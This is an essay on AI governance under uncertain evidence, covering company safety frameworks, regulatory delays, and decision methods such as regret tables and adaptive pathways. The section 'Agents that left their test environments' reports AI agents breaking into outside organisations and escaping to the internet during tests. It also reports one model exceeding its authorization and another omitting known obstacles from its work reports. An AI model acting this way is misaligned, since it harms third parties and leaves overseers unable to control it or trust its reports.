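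Competition puts pressure on a company's own commitments too. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But a trigger is useful because everyone knows the response in advance, and a response that depends on rivals' positions is much harder to predict. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress doubled in speed that same year. SB 53 lets a large developer rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

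People can also disagree about whether a trigger has been met. After reading METR's report on Anthropic, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra thought the company had already crossed its own policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Because of Anthropic's redactions, only the company and the few outsiders it had invited could observe the trigger.

OpenAI's framework has been tested more openly. It has two levels of danger, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI must have strong safeguards before releasing a model at either level, and also while developing one at the Critical level. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra also met that threshold in November, and was the first model OpenAI released that met the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

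Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with following its procedure in public and not denying an awkward result. The procedure called for safeguards, and OpenAI released both models with them. Readers who assumed that "Critical" meant "stop" had misunderstood what it triggered. Whether the safeguards were strong enough is a separate question, which OpenAI decided itself.

### Agents that left their test environments

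During 2026 several frontier models accessed computers without permission. In July OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests with faulty settings, some as early as April.

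In September an OpenAI research model used another configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems, and they found previously unknown weaknesses. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October without internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, also found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

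In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model wasn't as good as OpenAI wanted at "staying within scope and authorization". On 17 November OpenAI instead released GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the company's model for the hardest projects.

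One conclusion from these events is that containment failed. The companies knew their models were good at hacking, since that was what they were testing, but still connected them to the outside world by mistake. The September escape happened two months after the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI already had reason to check its settings. An accurate forecast of the models' ability wouldn't have helped much, because the weak point was the containment.

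The other conclusion is that the system corrected itself. OpenAI noticed the September escape, stopped work, repaired its systems and let outsiders look for more weaknesses. Tests then showed that a finished model was unreliable in the way people had feared after the incidents, and the company cancelled its planned release.

The evidence for failure is stronger, because third parties suffered the break-ins and could confirm them. Only OpenAI knows how bad GPT-6.1 Astra's results were, or how bad they would have had to be to stop the release of a more valuable product. It is also unclear how much better its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, was. That model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of intended behaviour and was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Still, the shelved release is evidence that a test can change what a company does, and there had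 been little such evidence before.

The 11-day pause itself provided hardly any extra time. If abilities double every four months, they grow by about 6% in 11 days. The pause was useful because OpenAI made repairs during it, and a much longer pause without repairs would not have had the same benefit.

### What grew while Europe prepared

Governments can take years to start enforcing new rules. The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but the Commission gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026. A quantity that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2^(D/T) over a delay of D months. Over those 24 months, a quantity that doubles every four months grows 64-fold, and one that doubles every seven months grows about 11-fold.

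Based on METR's data, the faster rate seems realistic for at least part of this period. The time horizon was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. It therefore doubled about every 113 days, or slightly less than four months. Both figures are highly uncertain, and the measurement became unreliable before the two years were over, so the true growth is unknown.

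The companies had duties for part of the 24 months, because the rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The Commission could not yet impose fines then, but companies that expected inspections later had some reason to comply early. Over the first 12 months, the growth is 8-fold at the faster rate and 3.3-fold at the slower one.

It would be wrong to conclude that the danger grew 64-fold. A time horizon measures the length of tasks, and its relation to success on any particular task isn't proportional. With METR's curve, and β again set to 1 for illustration, a model's chance of completing three harmful tasks changes like this as its time horizon grows from one hour to 64:

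| Time the task takes a person | Chance of success before | Chance of success after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 86% | 99.7% | 1.2-fold |
| 8 hours | 11% | 89% | 8-fold |
| 1,000 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 60-fold |

The harm also depends on how often someone attempts the task, how much damage a success does and how many attempts the safeguards block. Suppose the chance of success rises 8-fold, but better safeguards let through only one attempt in 100 instead of one in 10. The expected harm then falls by a fifth, even though the model is far more capable. If a developer removes the safeguards or connects the model to the internet by mistake, the expected harm can immediately multiply with no change in the time horizon.

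Some long tasks, such as translating a novel, are harmless, while a dangerous task may take an expert only a few minutes. Most novices in the 2025 biology trial failed at the laboratory work even though their models could answer hard questions about viruses. To assess the risk, a regulator has to measure access, safeguards and how people use the models, and none of these has a trend line comparable to the 64-fold one.

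## Deciding on AI rules while the evidence is incomplete

A regulator who lacks figures on access, safeguards and use can wait for researchers to collect them or write rules without them, and either choice can be a serious mistake.

### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the work, with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report makes no specific policy recommendations.

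In 2025, several AI companies' tests couldn't rule out that their new models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. The companies released the models with extra safeguards. The results of the laboratory trial with novices came too late to inform those decisions.

In Collingridge's version of the problem, regulators eventually get the evidence. But AI companies may replace a model before anyone finishes studying it, so a regulator who waits can end up with good evidence about a product that few people still use.

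### What a panel that may not prescribe can contribute

In August 2025 the United Nations (UN) General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI for all governments. According to the UN's *FAQ*, the panel's 40 members came from more than 2,600 applicants, with no more than two of any nationality. They publish a yearly report and can add briefs on particular subjects. The UN cannot edit their findings. They are not allowed to study military AI, set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy.

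In its preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes the same dilemma as Bengio and colleagues. The two bodies did not reach this view independently, since Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and the panel cites the earlier report when it explains the dilemma. The United Nations (2026) promised the panel's first comprehensive report for 2027.

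The panel's list of missing evidence is more useful than its statement of the problem. Researchers can't yet tell whether saving time on individual tasks will make economies more productive. Young Americans in jobs exposed to AI have fared worse, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment or wages. AI is making it easier to develop biological weapons, but the panel considers the extent of the risk poorly understood.

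Regulators most lack evidence on whether the rules themselves work. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to voluntary codes, and found that people rarely measure their effectiveness in practice. Some instruments have no means of measurement, and others record only inputs. In Brainard's terms, governments are deciding how strongly to apply an instrument without knowing its average effect or how much that effect varies. The panel is planning a brief on how to evaluate these instruments, which could help a ministry more than another account of what AI can do.

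A panel with this mandate can still be very useful to governments, many of which have no staff who can assess a frontier model. A common account of the evidence lets them check what companies tell them. The panel can also describe the likely results of several possible rules without choosing one. But it analyses existing research and has no power to demand data. The companies design most of the safety tests of their own models and decide what to share beyond what the law requires, so gaps in what they publish carry over into the panel's analysis.

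The panel also can't decide how much risk people should accept. At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments, "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). His advice rests on a judgement about which mistake would be worse. He was free to make that judgement, but the panel may not make it for governments. The panel sometimes comes close to doing so. It calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between AI developers, governments and scientists, which reads much like a recommendation.

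### How much proof should a rule need?

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill setting safety rules for the largest AI models, and insisted that regulation be based on empirical evidence. The investor Martin Casado wanted governments to hold off on new kinds of rules until they understood AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote both men in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* and argue that such a high standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks.

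Some argue that the available evidence about AI is biased. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong. Companies also fund or employ many of the researchers who study AI. Harms that build up slowly across a society are harder to study than wrong answers on a test, and a disaster that hasn't happened yet leaves no data. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it exploded in 1986. A shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of disaster on every flight would complete nine flights 39% of the time, so Challenger's clean record was weak evidence of safety.

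Casper and colleagues also point out that industries have used demands for proof to delay regulation. A cancer doctor told the United States Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco "unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". Their other examples are acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. The danger was real in all four cases, so these examples can't show how often a demand for proof prevents a useless rule. Nobody had proof that the Brookhaven accelerator was dangerous either, and going ahead with it did no harm.

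Casper and colleagues propose starting with rules that produce evidence. These are process rules, which require a company to test, document and report what it is doing, whereas substantive rules limit what it may build or sell. They list 15 goals for evidence-seeking rules and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States could all do much more to meet them.

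Casper and colleagues criticize, among others, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, who wanted risks to meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. They find the article's proposals vague and complain that it did not disclose the company ties of five of the 17 researchers. Such ties are a good reason to check the article's argument carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong.

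The two camps are closer than this exchange suggests, because a duty to report does not commit governments to much. Supporters of evidence-based policy have since proposed that governments encourage testing before release, make companies publish more about their safety practices, collect reports of harm, and protect outside researchers who probe models in good faith. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), AI researchers from around the world also ask policymakers to set up "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure". The two camps still seriously disagree about placing strict limits on companies before the evidence comes in.

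### The case against early limits

In a RAND report on forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), Sarma and colleagues describe possible drawbacks of early limits, including compliance costs that can favour big companies over new ones. A cost of $2 million a year is 20% of revenue for a company earning $10 million, but 0.002% for one earning $100 billion. A legislature can exempt small companies, as California did from the heaviest duties in its later law, but those companies may then hesitate to grow past the size cutoff.

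An early rule may target the wrong thing. Some legislators chose training compute as a threshold before reasoning models weakened the link between compute and ability. A limit on a model's hacking skills could hurt people who use those skills to find and fix security flaws. Companies that have paid to comply with a rule may defend it against newcomers, which makes a mistake harder to correct.

As Sarma and colleagues note, nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. This makes the loss as easy to exaggerate as to overlook. Opponents of early rules who ask for proof of the danger seldom offer comparable proof of the lost innovation. Sarma and colleagues also warn of the opposite excess, in which people can use a possible catastrophe to justify almost any precaution.

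Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on extinction probabilities. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly. They would put resilience first, strengthening society's defences rather than restricting who may build or obtain powerful models. They argue that such restrictions concentrate AI in a few companies and fail as soon as somebody gets around them.

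Resilience has the advantage of not depending on a precise forecast. A hospital that repairs its software is safer from human hackers too, even if AI progress stops. According to IISD, a Canadian research institute, Bengio and colleagues also consider resilience critical, including stronger infrastructure and tools for detecting AI-generated content. But defenders need time to find and repair weak points, and being prepared to recover is of little use if the harm is irreversible. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience is therefore strongest if change is slow, as they expect.

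### The price of waiting

How much speed matters is easier to see with numbers. Let p be the probability that a danger is real, and suppose it does 100 units of harm if it is. A rule costs 10. If the government introduces it now, it prevents 80% of the harm. If the government waits until the danger is confirmed, it pays for the rule only if it is needed, but the rule then prevents a smaller share, r. The expected losses are

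acting now: 10 + 20p

waiting: p × (10 + 100(1 − r))

Acting now is better when

p > 10/(10 + 100(0.8 − r))

| Share of the harm a later rule prevents | Acting now is better if the probability of danger exceeds |
|---|---|
| 70% | 50% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 20% | 14% |

Two advisers might put the probability of danger at 20% and 40%. Both should advise waiting if a later rule would still prevent 70% of the harm, and acting now if it would prevent only 20%. Their disagreement affects the decision only when the figure is in between, such as 50%. A government could therefore spend years trying to settle which forecast is better when it would learn more by asking how quickly it is losing the ability to prevent the harm.

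How much is lost by waiting for evidence depends on the technology. Suppose a rule could prevent 80% of the harm today, but confirming the danger takes two years. If the preventable share halves every ten years, it falls to about 70% in that time. If it halves every year, it falls to 20%. Control can also disappear in a single day, when a developer releases an open-weight model. Anyone can then download the numbers that make up the model, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that the developer can't take it back. For a danger from such a model, a rule that applies before release may prevent far more harm than the same rule a week later.

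Critics of early rules can use this calculation too. Suppose officials misunderstand the danger, so that their early rule prevents only 40% of the harm, while a better-informed later rule would prevent 50%. Waiting is then better at any probability of danger, including 100%. A higher cost also favors waiting. If the rule costs 30 instead of 10, whether it is introduced early or late, and the other numbers stay as in the table, the threshold in the middle row rises from 25% to 50%.

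Adding a duty to report makes Casper and colleagues' proposal more precise. Suppose the duty costs 1 and reveals the danger early enough for a later rule to prevent 50% of the harm instead of 20%. The expected loss is 1 + 60p with the duty and 90p without it, so the duty lowers the expected loss if p exceeds 3.3%. It is also better than an immediate strict rule if p is below 22.5%. A cheap rule that produces evidence can therefore be justified on much weaker evidence than a strict one. This assumes that companies report honestly, that their tests reveal the danger, and that the government then acts.

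### Choosing without agreed probabilities

The calculation still needs a value for p, or at least a range, and experts on AI often can't agree on one. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has published scenarios for AI up to 2030 that range from a plateau to faster progress. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, notes that the OECD assigned them no probabilities and thought the evidence too weak to rule any out.

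Robert Lempert and other researchers at RAND developed a method called robust decision making for decisions under deep uncertainty, such as how to plan a region's water supply for a changing climate. Analysts who use it look for a policy that does reasonably well in many futures, even if it isn't the best in the most likely one.

1. **List the choices.** Write down the goals, the possible policies, and the things nobody can predict.
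2. **Try every policy in many futures.** A computer model may run thousands of combinations, without anyone having to say how likely each one is.
3. **Find where each policy fails.** A water plan may work unless rainfall drops by a fifth and the population also grows.
4. **Improve the policies and repeat.** Change or combine them to repair the worst failures, then test them again.

One way to compare policies is by their regret, which is the loss from a policy minus the loss from the best available policy in the same future. For example, leaving an umbrella at home in a storm has a larger regret than carrying one on a dry day.

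This example compares three policies for AI across three possible futures. The first future has no danger, the second has the danger officials expected, and the third has a different one. As before, an untreated danger does 100 units of harm, and a rule does 10.

- **Wait.** Officials write a rule after the danger is confirmed, and it prevents 20% of the harm.
- **Strict rule now.** This rule prevents 80% of the expected danger and none of an unexpected one, for which officials need a second, late rule that prevents 20%.
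- **Report and prepare.** For a cost of 3, companies report what they find and the government keeps a rule ready. When officials use it, at the usual cost of 10, it prevents 60% of the expected danger or 40% of an unexpected one.

The table gives the total loss, with the regret in brackets:

| Policy | No danger | Expected danger | Unexpected danger | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 90 (60) | 90 (17) | 60 |
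| Strict rule now | 10 (10) | 30 (0) | 100 (27) | 27 |
| Report and prepare | 3 (3) | 53 (23) | 73 (0) | 23 |

The policy of reporting and preparing has the smallest worst case, although it is the best policy only if the danger is unexpected. The fourth step is to try to improve the policies. The strict rule fails against an unexpected danger, while preparation does too little against the expected one. A government that adopts both loses 13, 33 and 83 in the three futures, and its largest regret falls to 13.

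This result required no probability estimates, but it depends on which futures the analysts chose. Leaving a future out has the same effect as calling it impossible. Including an outlandish one can give it too much weight, because the largest regret may come from a case that hardly anyone takes seriously. Analysts can reduce this problem by counting the futures in which a policy does badly instead of looking only at the worst one, but the count also depends on which futures they included.

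### Rules that change as evidence arrives

A government doesn't have to choose all its policies at once. Planners who use adaptive pathways map out a sequence of measures in advance and decide what would make them move from one to the next. Britain's Environment Agency plans London's flood defences in this way. It keeps the present defences in good order, monitors the sea level, and can bring forward larger works if the sea rises faster than expected. A pathway for AI might look like this:

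1. **Start with a measure that is useful now.** The largest developers have to report test results and serious incidents.
2. **Work out when it will stop being enough.** That might be when a model can carry out a damaging cyberattack for someone without expert skills.
3. **Prepare the next measures.** These could be outside audits and then a licence before release. Officials check that the first measure doesn't make the later ones harder to adopt.
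4. **Set the trigger early enough.** It has to fire before the danger arrives, with enough time left to introduce the next measure.
5. **Keep measuring.** If the triggers turn out to be badly chosen, move them.

The fourth step is much harder for AI than for a river. If the sea rises by 1 cm a year and a barrier takes 15 years to build, engineers have to start when the sea is 15 cm below the level that requires the barrier. If a dangerous ability doubles every six months and the next measure takes two years to put in place, the trigger has to be set at a sixteenth of the dangerous level. Companies could then reasonably object that their models are nowhere near dangerous. If the legislature has already approved the measure and the regulator needs only six months to apply it, the trigger can be set at half the dangerous level, where the problem is easier to see and the objection is weaker.

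The members of the Montreal Protocol did something similar when they agreed in advance on a procedure for tightening its limits. But the chemicals it covered built up over decades, and its members had a fairly clear measure of success.

### RAND's advice on AGI forecasts

Sarma and colleagues apply much of this thinking to AGI. They want officials to use forecasts to build scenarios rather than plan around a single date. They think governments should prepare for an early arrival of AGI as military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on its probability. They trust trends in computing power and investment more than any predicted year. They also want more conditional forecasts that compare outcomes under different policies.

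One proposal divides policies by how much they depend on when AGI arrives. Technical staff, the ability to test models, and forums for international coordination are useful whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050. Aggressive near-term safety requirements make sense mainly if it arrives soon, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs relies on there being time. Under the proposal, security measures would be based on what a model can demonstrably do, even before its release, and help for workers on observed changes in jobs and wages. But governments would have to build the benefit and training systems beforehand, because those take years to set up.

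Language models drafted most of this advice. Sarma and colleagues disclose that they used GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, while human researchers directed the work, checked the facts and revised the text. The makers of those models have a stake in how governments respond to AGI, which is one more reason to check the advice against its sources. However, RAND's human analysts have used its main ideas for decades. The advice is also written mainly for the American government and treats American leadership in AI as a goal. A policy that is robust by that standard may look much worse from a country that has to buy its AI abroad.

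In the report's summary, Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers for reassessing a strategy, such as AI completing several-week software projects by itself or automating more than half of AI research. In a later chapter, they warn against treating such indicators as "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. AI has already passed professional exams and reached other milestones that would once have seemed remarkable, and no single one led to a dramatic change in policy. The two passages are compatible if a trigger starts a review but doesn't fix the response in advance.

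Xavier goes further and wants some responses to be automatic. If certain abilities or patterns of misuse appear, a public institution would have to tighten access, bring in independent reviewers or suspend the system. He acknowledges that he has not tested his proposal, which synthesizes other work.

A review takes time, and the AI system's ability may keep growing in the meantime. An automatic response avoids that delay but may be the wrong one, because the people who wrote it couldn't know the circumstances in which it would apply. A sensible compromise would be to automate minor, reversible steps, such as an extra test or a brief delay before release, and leave more disruptive steps to a review.

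### What these methods still need to know

Critics can object that robust and adaptive methods only replace some unknowns with others. The regret table does not use probabilities, but it does use costs and estimates of how well each policy works, such as the 80% of harm that the strict rule prevents. These numbers were invented for the example, and hardly anyone has measured them for real AI rules. Preparation also works only if officials notice the danger in time.

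The objection holds up well when we change the assumptions. In the next table, a late trigger means that the prepared rule prevents only 20% of any danger, no more than if the government had waited. An expensive strict rule costs 40 instead of 10, perhaps because it keeps out competitors. The entries are each policy's largest regret:

| Policy | Original numbers | Late trigger | Expensive strict rule | Both problems |
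|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 60 | 60 | 37 | **30** |
| Strict rule now | 27 | **10** | 57 | 40 |
| Report and prepare | 23 | 63 | **3** | 33 |
| Strict rule, report and prepare | **13** | 13 | 43 | 43 |

Each of the four policies ranks best in one column, so people who disagree about AI rules could all use this method correctly and each get the answer they started with. If the trigger fires late, the policy of reporting and preparing drops from second place to last.

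But the exercise does narrow the disagreement. The combined policy's largest regret is 13 in both of the first two columns, so it hardly depends on the trigger. It depends heavily on what the strict rule costs. A government choosing between these policies should therefore study that cost first. This is easier than estimating the probability of a catastrophe, and the government can begin by looking at what companies spend complying with existing rules and how many competitors leave the market.

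The effects of policy instruments are harder to learn. A regulator could introduce a rule for some developers before others and compare the results, but there are only a few frontier developers. Suppose the rule applies to five of ten developers and cuts their yearly chance of a serious incident from 40% to 20%. In a year, the regulator would expect one incident among the five with the rule and two among the others, a difference that could easily be due to luck. The regulator could learn sooner by tracking more common events, such as failed security tests, provided they are related to serious incidents.

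Another weakness of triggers is that companies hold much of the information they depend on. Sarma and colleagues consider the share of AI research done by AI the most relevant early sign of very rapid progress, but the best data on it are internal company records. They want the companies to develop standard measurements, and suggest that a trusted group could share the figures with regulators. A company has a reason to delay reporting bad news if the report would stop a release. Outside inspectors and legal protection for employees who report problems would make such delays harder, though not impossible.

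Before any danger appears, a government can measure how long it would take to respond to a trigger. It could give its agencies and the AI companies a fictional test result and record how long they take to confirm it, agree on who is in charge and put the planned safeguard in place. If that takes nine months and the plan allows for three, officials can speed up the response or set an earlier trigger.
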